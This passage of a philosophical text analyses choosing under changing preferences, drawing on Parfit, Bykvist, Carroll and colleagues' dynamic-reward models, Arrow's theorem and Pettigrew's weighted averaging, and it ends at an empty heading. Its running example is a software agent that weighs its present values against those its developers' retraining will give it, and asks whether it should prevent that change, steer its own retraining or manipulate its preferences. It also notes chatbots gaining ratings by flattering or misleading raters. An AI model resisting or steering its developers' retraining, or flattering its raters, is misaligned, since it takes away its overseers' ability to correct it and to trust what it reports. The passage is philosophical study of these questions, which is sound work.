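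This explains her loyalty, but it doesn't show that the young man's preferences are better. The instrumental theory gives him a reason to sign the document when he is young and a reason to try to revoke it later. It gives a ranking for each date but no way to decide between them. Thinking of the heir as someone else doesn't help the young man either, since he would then need a reason to think he may give away someone else's land. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) also finds the case more complex than Parfit supposes, and argues that Parfit's view of persons might be far harder to live with than he allows.

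The software agent today ranks the full climate model first (10), the small one second (6) and the protein database last (0). But the retrained agent can follow the same theory, and it will build the database if it has the computing time. Unless today's agent can prevent this, its choice is between the small model and the database, so it should build the small model.

### Choices that create their own judges

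The opposite policy is to follow the preferences one will have afterwards. The best argument for it is that the later self has experienced the outcome and has to live with it. Under this policy, the software agent should save the computing time for the database (10, against 4 for the full climate model and 3 for the small one). The argument from experience is weak here, though, because retraining teaches the agent nothing, so its new preferences are no better informed than its old ones.

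The policy of doing what you will later prefer has a different problem when your choice determines your later preferences. Krister Bykvist gives two examples in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. In the first, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever he chooses, so the policy supports both options. In the second, an unmarried person knows that marriage would give her perfectionist ideas about marriage, so that she would prefer to be unmarried. If she stays unmarried, her standards will be less exacting and she will prefer to be married, so the policy supports neither option.

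A person could let the preferences he actually ends up with decide which option is best. Then the philosopher's life is best for him only if he becomes a philosopher, so he can't tell which option is best until he knows which he will take. Bykvist objects that someone who already knows what he will do has nothing left to deliberate about.

Bykvist also argues that two natural principles contradict each other in these cases. To state them, he distinguishes preferring something from favouring it, which means having a positive attitude to it. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but their attitude to not having one is neutral. In the grid below, which he calls Case 4, a positive number means that a woman favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and 0 that she is neutral. Each number represents her attitude to the life as a whole, and she keeps that attitude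 for as long as she lives.

| | Attitude to the life in w1 | Attitude to the life in w2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the life in w1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the life in w2 | 8 | 6 |

The first principle is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Her life in w1 scores 0 when she leads it and her life in w2 scores 6, so only her life in w2 is good for her. She therefore can't be better off in w1.

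The second principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. She prefers the life in w1 both in w1, by 0 to −2, and in w2, by 8 to 6. So the life in w1 is better for her, which contradicts the first result. The argument doesn't depend on her attitudes in w1 and w2 being on the same scale, because it uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row.

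Bykvist keeps the first principle and rejects Dominance. He compares lives by the attitude the person would have to each while leading it, which means reading the grid along its diagonal. In Case 4 this compares 0 with 6, so w2 is better. The preference she would have in w2 for the other life doesn't count, because she would not be leading that life.

He supports this with a case in which the numbers are −20 and −20 in w1, and 20 and 20 in w2. Whichever life she leads, she is indifferent between the two. If only comparisons mattered, the lives would be equally good for her, yet she would detest the first and love the second. Dominance can also go round in a circle when there are three lives:

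- In w1 she ranks them w3, w1, w2.
- In w2 she ranks them w1, w2, w3.
- In w3 she ranks them w2, w3, w1.

She prefers w1 to w2 in both w1 and w2, w2 to w3 in both w2 and w3, and w3 to w1 in both w3 and w1. Dominance then implies that each life is better than the next and the last is better than the first. If Dominance required her preferences to agree in all three worlds, it would avoid this circle by ranking none of the lives. But Bykvist sees no reason why her attitudes in w3 should affect the comparison between w1 and w2. The change would also leave the contradiction in Case 4.

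These results undermine dominance across times only when the choice itself changes the preferences. Brandt's son will have the same desires at each age whichever present his father buys, so the results don't apply to his case. If preferences didn't depend on the choice in Bykvist's grid, its two rows would be identical, and Dominance and the diagonal couldn't conflict.

Bykvist's numbers for the other examples also give clear answers. The diagonal values are 0 and 8 in his version of the career choice and −2 and 6 in his version of the marriage case, so the signs alone are enough to decide. But if the philosopher would favour both careers, we need to know which he would favour more. Bykvist points out that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also proposes measuring how strongly a person favours something by how much she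 prefers it to something she is neutral about, which provides a meaningful zero but no common unit.

Bykvist's rule resembles Heathwood's, which counts a desire only if the person has it when she gets its object. But Heathwood's rule deals with changes within one life, while Bykvist assumes that attitudes stay constant within each life and sets aside conflicts over time. The software agent's developers will retrain it whatever it does, so Bykvist's rule doesn't directly apply. It would apply if they retrained the agent as soon as it saved the time, and never retrained it otherwise. The agent would then compare the 6 it now gives the small climate model with the 10 it would give the database after retraining. If 0 marks a neutral attitude in each column, the agent would favour whichever outcome it brought about, so the answer depends on a common unit that the example doesn't provide.

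### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

If each outcome is judged by the preferences that come with it, an agent can do better by acquiring preferences that are easy to satisfy. *The Desire Machine* raises this objection with a device that alters a person's brain so that she desires everything that happens. She leaves it with no frustrations, no motive to change anything, and a deep lethargy. Judged by the desires she has while living it, this life could hardly go better, but few people would choose it.

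The paper builds up to the machine in small steps. Suppose someone can acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, and would favour whichever desire she acquired. Woodworking is more feasible, which seems to break the tie. But if being easy to satisfy makes a desire better, the best desires are those the world already satisfies. The paper notes that Bykvist has endorsed a similar principle elsewhere, though his concerns how much each possible self wants the life it leads, not feasibility.

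The same thing could happen to an artificial agent. Suppose the software agent could choose what its retraining would teach it to value. A version that valued idle computing time at 1,000 would score higher by its own preferences than any version that built something. The agent would reject that retraining if it chose by its present preferences, because it doesn't value idle time that highly now.

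Bykvist's rule is partly protected against this. Because it counts favouring and not mere wanting, a person can't improve her life by acquiring aversions to headaches she was never going to have. The rule also considers only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic. A defender could deny that desires produced by surgery are autonomous, which would exclude the machine. This reply is less helpful when someone slowly and willingly lowers her ambitions until they match her circumstances.

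A second reply is that a change of desires is rational only if it builds on the desires a person already has and makes them more coherent, and that the machine's changes are too drastic to do this. *The Desire Machine* rejects this reply. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five, and this is not a failing. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. Even if the reply succeeded, it would explain only why she shouldn't enter the machine, and wouldn't refute the claim that she would be better off inside.

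The paper's own solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object merits being desired. The machine would make her desire all the injustice in the world, but on this view satisfying that desire would add little or nothing to her well-being. This is the right answer, but it relies on a standard independent of her actual desires. Because that standard determines how much each preference counts, the preferences held while living an outcome are no longer enough to evaluate it.

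### Idealised preferences

Another option is to defer to the preferences an agent would have under ideal conditions, as Parfit's deliberative version does for the moment of choice. This is attractive because many conflicts between earlier and later preferences come from ignorance. Bykvist agrees that more information would resolve some of his cases. If an unmarried person favours marriage only on condition that he would still favour it once married, he would lose that desire on learning that he wouldn't.

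Ideals don't usually depend on whether the person will still care about them. A person can want to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred can favour being married whether or not he would like it. As Heathwood argued, full information need not settle what a person wants. That also depends on his character, which the choice may change.

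Defining ideal desires as those of someone who knows what is truly desirable and cares about nothing else would guarantee agreement. But as Bykvist says, the desires then add nothing to the facts about what is desirable. If two options are equally desirable, such a person is indifferent between them, so her preferences can't break the tie.

Better information can't favour either column of the software agent's table, because the example assumes the agent's beliefs are the same in both. An idealiser would have to judge whether climate models or protein databases are more worth building. That may be a sensible question, but it can't be answered from the agent's preferences, because the numbers would be the same whether the developers corrected a mistake by retraining the agent or made one.

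### A formal model of changing rewards

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four colleagues consider these proposals in a more general setting. They model an artificial system acting on behalf of a person, and the preferences that change are the person's, not the system's.

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy specifies what to do in every situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

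A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ. Each θ includes whatever affects how the person evaluates things, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next θ together, so the system's actions can change what the person wants. Any R_θ can score any step, including steps taken while the person was in another cognitive state.

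A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all the steps. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Treating θ as part of the state of the world would not remove the ambiguity, because it would not determine which reward function should count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. One looks only a single step ahead. The other seven are:

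| Objective | How it uses the person's reward functions |
|---|---|
| Initial reward | Scores every step by the one he has at the start |
| Final reward | Scores every step by the one he has at the end |
| Real-time reward | Scores each step by the one he has at that step |
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by those he might have had by then without the system, weighted by their probability |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time reward, but the system must not alter how his reward functions evolve |
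| Privileged reward | Scores every step by one that the designer considers correct |
| ParetoUD | Requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by every reachable one, then excludes any policy that another permitted policy improves on |

Their example of Derek, a would-be poet, exposes several problems. Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will be averse to the life. The example comes from Parfit, whose strongest desire from age 7 to 24 was to be a poet. But in Parfit's version he only lost the desire, without deciding that poetry mattered less. The new version has the structure of Bykvist's marriage case, because whichever life Derek leads, he will want the other.

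Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant turns Derek into a poet and endlessly encourages him to remain one. He then scores each step of his life at −10. The objective ignores changes in preference, but it still gives the assistant a reason to cause them, because the best outcome by Derek's initial preferences requires a life that will change those preferences. The objective can also have the opposite fault of keeping a person as he is. In another example, Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more conspiracy material. The system keeps showing it to him, and if he happens to recover, it draws him back in.

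Natural shifts was meant to allow for the ways people develop on their own. It doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant again pushes him into poetry. Using a privileged reward function has the same result if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek's. This approach is the formal counterpart of idealised preferences, and includes proposals to correct for people's cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with it if the designer chooses well, but that is difficult in complex settings, and the model doesn't determine which function to choose.

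Real-time reward would count Derek's misery against making him a poet. It resembles Bykvist's remedy, because each step is judged only by the preferences held at that step. It also faces the objection from easily satisfied preferences. Suppose Bob begins with no interest in conspiracy theories. Exposing him to them yields a reward of −100 on the first step, but he values each later exposure at 100. If the interaction lasts three steps or more, converting him maximizes real-time reward.

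Final reward makes this worse, since Bob's initial objection doesn't count at all once he has changed. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

The two remaining objectives avoid these results by being cautious. The constrained objective forbids the assistant to make Derek a poet, because that would change his preferences. But it also forbids therapy or teaching that would change a person for the better, and in most of the examples it permits only inaction. ParetoUD allows the system to influence people when every reachable version of them would accept the result. Derek as a poet would object to having become one, so the assistant must leave him with his unfulfilled ambition. Inaction is also the only policy ParetoUD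 allows in Bob's case.

The paper's most important point may be that the same numbers can describe very different cases. Bob's conversion looks like manipulation, but the numbers could equally describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and comes to love playing, where the influence looks like good teaching. If so, no rule that uses only the reward functions and their dynamics can give the right answer in both cases. This argument is better than the list of failures because, as with Brandt's list, eight flawed objectives don't prove that a ninth would also be flawed. Carroll and colleagues say only that a definitive notion of optimality may not be possible.

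Two later proposals look for the missing information outside the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a broadly scoped system can't take changing preferences as its target and should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Kanwal and Tran would regulate how a system influences preferences over time. They want the person to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want the changes to have a sound basis in knowledge, with limits on manipulation. These conditions could distinguish Bob from the piano student, but they wouldn't determine which career Bykvist's philosopher should choose, because both might change him in ways that meet every condition.

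### When the agent's own objective changes

The definition of normative ambiguity applies easily to an agent whose own objective changes. The software agent's situation is ambiguous in this sense because the best plan by its present numbers is to build the full climate model, while the best plan by its later numbers is to build the database. Any agent that can influence its own retraining also faces the temptation to acquire easily satisfied preferences. Complaints about manipulation are harder to apply, since the agent isn't doing anything to another person.

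A more important difference is who carries out the plan. Derek's assistant can serve his initial preferences for years because its own objective doesn't change when his preferences do. The software agent can adopt the initial-reward objective today, but retraining may remove that objective along with everything else the agent values.

The model's reward functions also score only steps in the world and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. An agent might mind being retrained, regardless of what it would build afterwards, but a DR-MDP can't represent this. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending the model.

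When the agent compares whole plans in the computing-time example, the full climate model scores highest under the initial-reward objective and the database scores highest under the final-reward objective. The real-time objective gives the same scores as Heathwood's rule, so the database also scores highest under it if the two columns share a scale. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives give the same result as the real-time objective because the agent's preferences will change in the same way whatever it does.

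ParetoUD requires a value for doing nothing, but not a common scale. Suppose that leaving the computing time unused is worth 0 in both columns. All three projects then do at least as well as inaction. The full climate model beats the small one in both columns, by 10 to 6 and by 4 to 3, so ParetoUD rules out the small model. That leaves the full climate model, at 10 now and 4 later, and the database, at 0 now and 10 later. Choosing between them requires a way to weigh one column against the other.

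## Combining the preferences of different times into one ranking

The software agent still has to choose between the full climate model, which it prefers now, and the protein database, which it will prefer after retraining. In economics, social choice theory studies how to turn the conflicting preferences of a group's members into one decision. Some philosophers apply the same methods to a single agent by treating the agent at each time as a member of a group.

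### From a circle to Arrow's theorem

Taking a vote, the obvious method, can fail, as Bykvist's circle of three lives in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows. The woman ranked the lives w3, w1, w2 in the first world; w1, w2, w3 in the second; and w2, w3, w1 in the third. The circle came from comparing each pair of lives using only her preferences in the two worlds being compared.

Each of these comparisons leaves out her preference in one world, which always goes the other way. The circle remains even when that preference is counted. Suppose a person will have these three orderings at thirty, forty-five and sixty, whatever she chooses, and she ranks each pair of options the way most of the orderings do. Every majority is two to one, and the majority preferences form the same circle. Every option therefore loses to some other option, even though her preferences are transitive at each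 age. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns any method that turns the orderings of a group's members into one ordering for the group. Pettigrew applies it to one person at different times in a 2018 draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. With times in place of people, the conditions are:

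- **Unrestricted domain:** the method produces a complete and transitive ordering from every possible combination of orderings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if the agent prefers A to B at every time, the overall ordering puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall ordering of A and B depends only on how the agent ranks A and B at each time.
- **No dictator:** there is no single time whose preferences always prevail, whatever the agent prefers at other times.

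If there are at least three options and a finite number of times, no method satisfies all four conditions.

A standard proof uses the same three orderings that produced the circle. Call a set of times decisive if, whenever the agent prefers one option to another at all of those times, the overall ordering ranks the first above the second. By Weak Pareto, the set of all times is decisive. Take any decisive set with more than one member and split it into two parts, P and Q. Suppose the times in P rank the options w1, w2, w3, the times in Q rank them w2, w3, w1, and any remaining times rank them w3, w1, w2.

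P and Q both prefer w2 to w3, so the overall ordering puts w2 above w3. If it also puts w1 above w3, it matches P's preference on that pair, although all the other times have the opposite preference. If it doesn't, it ranks w3 at least as high as w1, so by transitivity it puts w2 above w1. It then matches Q's preference on that pair, although all the other times have the opposite preference. By independence, this result doesn't depend on where each time ranks the third option, and a further step extends it from one pair to every pair. So either P or Q is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive time, which is a dictator.

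Brandt rejected rules one at a time, whereas Arrow's theorem covers every method that uses only orderings. It does not cover methods that use other information, and it matters only if its conditions are reasonable to impose.

### Which conditions suit a single agent

Unrestricted domain is easier to doubt for one agent than for a society, because a person's preferences at forty usually resemble those at thirty-nine. Suppose an agent's preferences drift along a single line, such as the political spectrum, and at each time it likes options less the further they are from its current position in either direction. Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that majority voting never produces a circle among an odd number of voters with such preferences. The winner is the middle voter's favourite. Here the voters are times, so the winner is the agent's favourite at the time when its position on the line is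 the middle one. This may suit some people who grow slowly more conservative with age. It doesn't help in Bykvist's case, because each of his three options comes last in one of the orderings, and the middle option on a line can never come last. There is also no reason to expect retraining to move an agent along a line.

Weak Pareto is the principle of dominance across times, restated as a condition on methods of combining preferences. Pettigrew thinks that agreement can be superficial, because people can agree for conflicting reasons. In one of his examples, Isaak and Jeremy both prefer an Italian restaurant to a Thai one. Isaak would love the Thai restaurant's chicken curry but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is on the menu. Jeremy thinks there is a 90 per cent chance, but would rather have what the Italian restaurant is serving that night. If we average their probabilities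 and average their utilities, the Thai restaurant has the higher expected utility, 4 compared with 2.5.

This conflict arises only when beliefs differ. Pettigrew avoids it within one agent by using only the agent's beliefs when it chooses. He argues that those beliefs, if rational, already take account of what the agent used to believe and what it might learn. For the same reason, he thinks his view isn't subject to Philippe Mongin's theorem that Weak Pareto often prevents a group's ordering from fitting any combination of probabilities and utilities. So Weak Pareto seems safe for fully described outcomes when the agent's future preferences don't depend on its choice.

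Pettigrew defends No Dictator by arguing that if present preferences always prevailed, the agent would never give up its present values unless doing so served those values. Letting the preferences of a later time always prevail would be equally one-sided. But on Parfit's present-aim theory, present preferences ought to prevail, and following them satisfies Arrow's other three conditions. So Arrow's theorem is an objection to choosing by present preferences only if we already think that the preferences of other times should count.

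Pettigrew gives up Independence. He considers the Borda count, which gives an option one point for coming last, two for coming second to last, and so on, and ranks the options by their total or average points. The full climate model gets 3 points now and 2 after retraining, the protein database gets 1 and 3, and the small climate model gets 2 and 1. The full model wins with 5 points, against 4 for the database and 3 for the small model.

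Suppose instead that the agent liked the small model least now but would prefer it to the full model after retraining. It would still prefer the full model to the database now, and the database to the full model after retraining. But the database would then win by 5 points to 4 only because the small model had moved in the rankings, which violates Independence.

Pettigrew doesn't think this is a serious fault, because the number of options ranked between two others is a rough sign of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. He adds that the usual complaint about the Borda count, that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, doesn't apply to an agent's own preferences at different times. An agent could still manipulate the count by changing what it wants. Pettigrew imagines someone who wants to join the police but whose future selves would all rather he became a librarian.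 He could make joining the police come out on top by learning to dislike the idea of being a librarian. Pettigrew doubts that people can easily do this, but an agent with some control over its own training might find it easier.

The number of options ranked between two others is only rough evidence of how strongly the agent prefers one to the other, though. If the software agent listed ten sizes of small climate model instead of one, the full model's lead over the database would grow from one point to ten, even though the agent would care no more about climate models than before. If the agent has access to the strengths of its preferences, it is better to use those directly.

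### Adding strengths of preference

Pettigrew's own proposal does this. He calls a person at a particular time a "self", and he thinks a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. For a possible history s of the world, which specifies the agent's preferences at each time, the formula is:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

U₁(s) is the utility that the agent's self at time 1 in history s gives to the whole of s, U₂(s) is the utility that its self at time 2 gives to s, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ can't be negative and must sum to 1, but they can vary from one history to another. If the agent doesn't know which history will follow an act, it multiplies each U(s) by the probability it now gives to s, supposing it performs the act, and adds the results. It should perform the act with the highest total.

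Aneri, another of Pettigrew's possible police recruits, could become a conservation officer instead. She currently gives the police a utility of 3 and conservation a utility of 5. If she joins the police, her utility for that career will rise to 10, but if she goes into conservation, her values won't change. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. Then joining the police scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

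The software agent has two relevant selves. If we weight them equally, we can rank the options by adding each option's two scores. The full climate model gets 10 + 4 = 14, the database gets 0 + 10 = 10, and the small model gets 6 + 3 = 9, so the agent should save its computing time for the full model. On these numbers, the full model beats the database whenever the agent's present preferences have a weight above 3/8.

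Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further than necessary from the views it combines. Suppose Omar, Pepijn and Quentin give a trip to the cinema utilities of 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts utilities of 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be bad, because 6 for the cinema and 4 for darts is closer to all three friends' utilities. If we plot each friend's pair of utilities as a point on a graph, the three points form a triangle, and the weighted averages are the points on or inside it. The points outside the triangle are exactly the ones that can be moved closer to all three corners at once.

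This result depends on measuring distance by squaring the differences, as in ordinary geometry, and Pettigrew derives that measure from five conditions. Four of them imply only that the distance depends on a sum in which each term increases with the difference between two utilities. The remaining condition concerns swapping two of a person's utilities. Suppose Anya's utilities for four games are 10, 7, 4 and 1, while Ben's are 8, 4, 6 and 2. Both prefer the first game to the second and the third to the fourth. If Anya swapped her first two utilities, or her last two, she would disagree with Ben about that pair. Pettigrew requires each swap to increase her distance from Ben by the same amount.

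Squaring meets this requirement, since Anya's sum of squared differences from Ben rises from 18 to 42 with either swap. Plain differences don't, since their sum rises from 8 to 10 with one swap and to 12 with the other. But it isn't obvious why a compromise between one person's values must treat the swaps as equally bad.

Pettigrew also points out that expected utility is itself a weighted average. If we imagine one fully informed version of the agent for each way the world might be, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities these versions would give it, weighted by how probable it is that each version is right. This makes averaging preferences across times seem less unusual. But although an agent can use evidence to judge how probable each possibility is, it can't use evidence in the same way to judge how much its future preferences matter.

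Even if the geometry is sound, the argument can't refute present-preference choice. Giving the present self a weight of 1 and every other self a weight of 0 still produces a weighted average, so it passes Pettigrew's test. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) summarises his separate argument for giving the other selves some weight. In his view, the present self decides on behalf of the whole person, so it must give every other self some weight unless something defeats that obligation. For example, it can ignore a self whose values it finds morally abhorrent. Pettigrew and Parfit disagree mainly about whether the present self chooses on behalf of the others.

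Matthias Hild raised a different difficulty for averaging, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends, Maura and Noni. They can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see the film *Washington*. If it is a biopic, Maura values seeing it at 3 and Noni at −5. If it is a political drama, Maura values seeing it at −5 and Noni at 3. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the kind she likes, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. The average is also 1, so they should go. But if we first average their utilities for each kind of film, we get −1 for both kinds, so they should stay at home.

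The same thing can happen to a person whose beliefs and values change together. Pettigrew's solution is to describe each history in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about before taking averages. This seems reasonable, and it makes no difference to the software agent, whose outcomes are already fully described.

### Selves from the past

Pettigrew's formula includes past selves, although Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that Brandt's claim requires every past self to have zero weight in every decision. A single case in which a person may reasonably give a past self some weight would therefore refute it.

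Pettigrew doesn't use the dying sceptic who asks for a priest as such a case, though it looks like one, because he thinks the man still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them, much as someone who values health may be tempted by a box of chocolates. If so, the man's present values are enough to explain why he shouldn't send for the priest. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* while she believes she has many years to live. On the way home she is in a car accident, and on her deathbed she asks for a priest. We are more willing to accept her request because her values really have changed.

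Pettigrew's own example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise and worked hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music, and now she wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends invite her to join a band. She would not have the university place without the sacrifices her earlier selves made for music. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance, so Blandine may reasonably give some weight to what she used to want.

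Pettigrew goes further and argues that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves is obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight, and more weight the larger the sacrifice. A natural objection is that Blandine abandoned her values, whereas Roshni's grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a group of selves, her earlier selves never abandoned their values either, because they still held them when they ceased to exist.

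This reply will convince only people who already think of a person as a group. Others can explain the appeal of the case by supposing that Blandine still feels some loyalty to her old project, which would be a present preference. Her case supports the claim that giving weight to past preferences is not irrational, but it is weaker evidence for an obligation to do so.

If the obligation did apply to the software agent, it could change what the agent chooses after retraining. Suppose the agent saves its computing time today, giving up the small climate model. The retrained agent benefits from this, so it might owe something to the preferences of the agent that saved the time. On the table's numbers, the retrained agent would build the full climate model if it gave those preferences a weight above 3/8. But Pettigrew makes an exception for favours done in order to be repaid. He counts these as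 investments, not sacrifices, and thinks they create no obligation. An agent that saved its time only so that its successor would build the climate model would seem to be making an investment.

### Selves that exist only if the agent makes a certain choice

When a choice affects the agent's later preferences, different options lead to different future selves. Bykvist gives two reasons against letting all the possible selves judge every option and adding up their verdicts. One is his case of the woman who would detest the first of two lives and love the second. She would rate both lives at −20 if she lived the first and at 20 if she lived the second, so each gets a total of 0 and the method ranks them equally.

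Bykvist's other reason is that adding an option can change the result. Suppose a woman is neutral about life w1 and gives life w2 a value of 20, whichever of the two she leads. The totals are 0 for w1 and 40 for w2. Then a third life becomes available, and if she led that one she would give w1 a value of 50 and w2 a value of 5. The totals are now 50 for w1 and 45 for w2, so the ranking has reversed. Bykvist sees no reason why the attitudes she would have in the third life should affect the comparison between the other two.

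Pettigrew's formula avoids both problems, because only the selves who exist in a history contribute to its score. In this it resembles Bykvist's own remedy, which judges each life by the attitude the person would have while leading it. But Pettigrew also counts the present self, who exists whatever the person chooses. The difference matters for the two prospective parents in his 2022 paper:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
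|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before choosing | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Neither person's values will change if they remain child-free. Suppose both give the present self a weight of 3/4 and the later self a weight of 1/4. For the happy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 and not adopting scores 12, so he should adopt despite his present preference. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 and not adopting scores 120, so he should remain child-free.

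The second verdict violates dominance across times. Before he chooses, the unhappy parent prefers being a parent, and he will prefer it afterwards whichever option he takes. Pettigrew accepts the result because adopting would make the man value his own life much less, and avoiding that is worth a slight regret about not having children. This seems right as a judgement about the man's welfare.

But his argument for averaging supports the verdict less well. Every possible self ranks the parent's life higher, so every weighted average of their utilities does too. The scores of 99 and 120 are therefore not such an average, and another pair of scores, about 113 and 106, is closer to all of the selves. To defend his verdict, Pettigrew has to apply the argument to each history separately and count only the selves in that history. Bykvist's examples give this restriction some support, but the argument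 from closeness does not.

Another difficulty arises when histories contain different numbers of selves. Suppose a shorter history has two selves, who each give it a utility of 10. A longer history has the same two selves, who again give it 10, and a third who gives it 7. With equal weights, the shorter history averages 10 and the longer one 9, so the agent should avoid the extra stretch of life, even if the third self would be glad to have it. Pettigrew concedes that requiring the weights to sum to 1 may be implausible in such cases, because average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise people's average welfare, faces the same problem about adding people to the world. Dropping the requirement would let the number of selves increase a history's score, but the theory would then need a way to count the selves in a life.

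### The problem of a common scale

The equal-weights calculation for the software agent assumed that a utility of 10 now and a utility of 10 after retraining represent equally strong preferences. But the unit of each column is arbitrary, and tripling all the later utilities changes the totals without changing the retrained agent's preferences:

| Project | Now | After retraining | Total | Total with later utilities tripled |
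|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full climate model | 10 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Protein database | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Small climate model | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

The full model ranks first in one version and the database ranks first in the other. Unless something makes one version correct, equal weights have no definite meaning, because tripling the later utilities has the same effect as tripling their weight. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with raising this problem in 2015 for a single person's selves at different times.

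For the software agent, only the unit of the utility scale matters, because adding 100 to every number in the later column would raise all three totals by 100 and leave their order the same. But Pettigrew shows that the zero matters too when the agent's choice determines which selves exist. With equal weights, Aneri's police career scores (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, more than conservation's 5. If we subtract 8 from all the utilities of her future police self, her preferences as an officer stay the same, but the police career now scores (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, less than conservation. The score for conservation doesn't change, because no police self exists in that history.

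One proposal for a common scale is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. The software agent's present utilities are then 1 for the full model, 0.6 for the small one and 0 for the database, and its later utilities are about 0.14, 0 and 1. The full model has the higher total, 1.14 against 1 for the database. But suppose the agent thinks of an outcome that it would now rate at −10 and would later rate no lower than the small model. The database is now halfway between the present self's worst and best outcomes, so its present utility rises to 0.5 and its total to 1.5, which is higher than the full model's 1.14. Pettigrew rejects the rule for this sort of reason, since a person can't make their life better just by imagining something worse.

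The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare different people's utilities. Aneri could compare her present and future utilities in the same way, by asking whether she would rather be her present self with one outcome or her future self with another. Pettigrew doubts that this will work in the cases that matter most, where the future self is hard to imagine. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't imagine what it is like to be changed by an experience such as parenthood until we have had it.

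A third idea, from Jacob Ross's work on choosing between moral theories, is to find two things that both selves value equally and use them to line up the selves' utility scales. According to Pettigrew, joining the police would change even how much Aneri values eating chocolate or vanilla ice cream, because the utility of eating either is an average over all the lives in which she might eat it. Once she is a police officer and values being one, that average is higher. At most, the difference in utility between eating chocolate and eating vanilla stays the same when everything else in her life is equal, which would give the two scales a common unit but not a common zero.

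Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in utility over time with differences in utility at one time. Suppose the software agent judges that its utility for the database will rise by as much as it now prefers the full model to the database, which is 10. Suppose it also judges that its utility for the full model will fall by as much as it now prefers the small model to the database, which is 6. Then its later utilities must be 0 + 10 = 10 for the database and 10 − 6 = 4 for the full model. These two judgements are enough to fix the zero and the unit of its later utility scale. Its attitudes to gambles then determine its later utility for the small model, which is 3, so the table's original numbers are correct.

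This method would work if the agent could make the judgements, but each judgement already compares the strength of a present preference with the strength of a later one. The method therefore measures strengths on a common scale without showing that such a scale exists. To argue that it does, Pettigrew relies on his view that the strength of a desire is a real feature of the mind, with characteristic effects. Someone who wants something more strongly will take greater risks to get it, hope for it more, and feel more disappointed without it.

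An agent's choices between gambles don't help compare the strength of its preferences at different times, since tripling its utilities leaves those choices unchanged. Hopes and disappointments might help, at least for people. A parent who remembers life without children may be able to tell roughly how much more she cares about her child than she used to care about her free time. But the comparison is less reliable before she has the child, when she needs it. It is unclear whether software has anything like hope or disappointment. If it doesn't, there may be no fact about which of the two totals is right.

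### Choosing the weights

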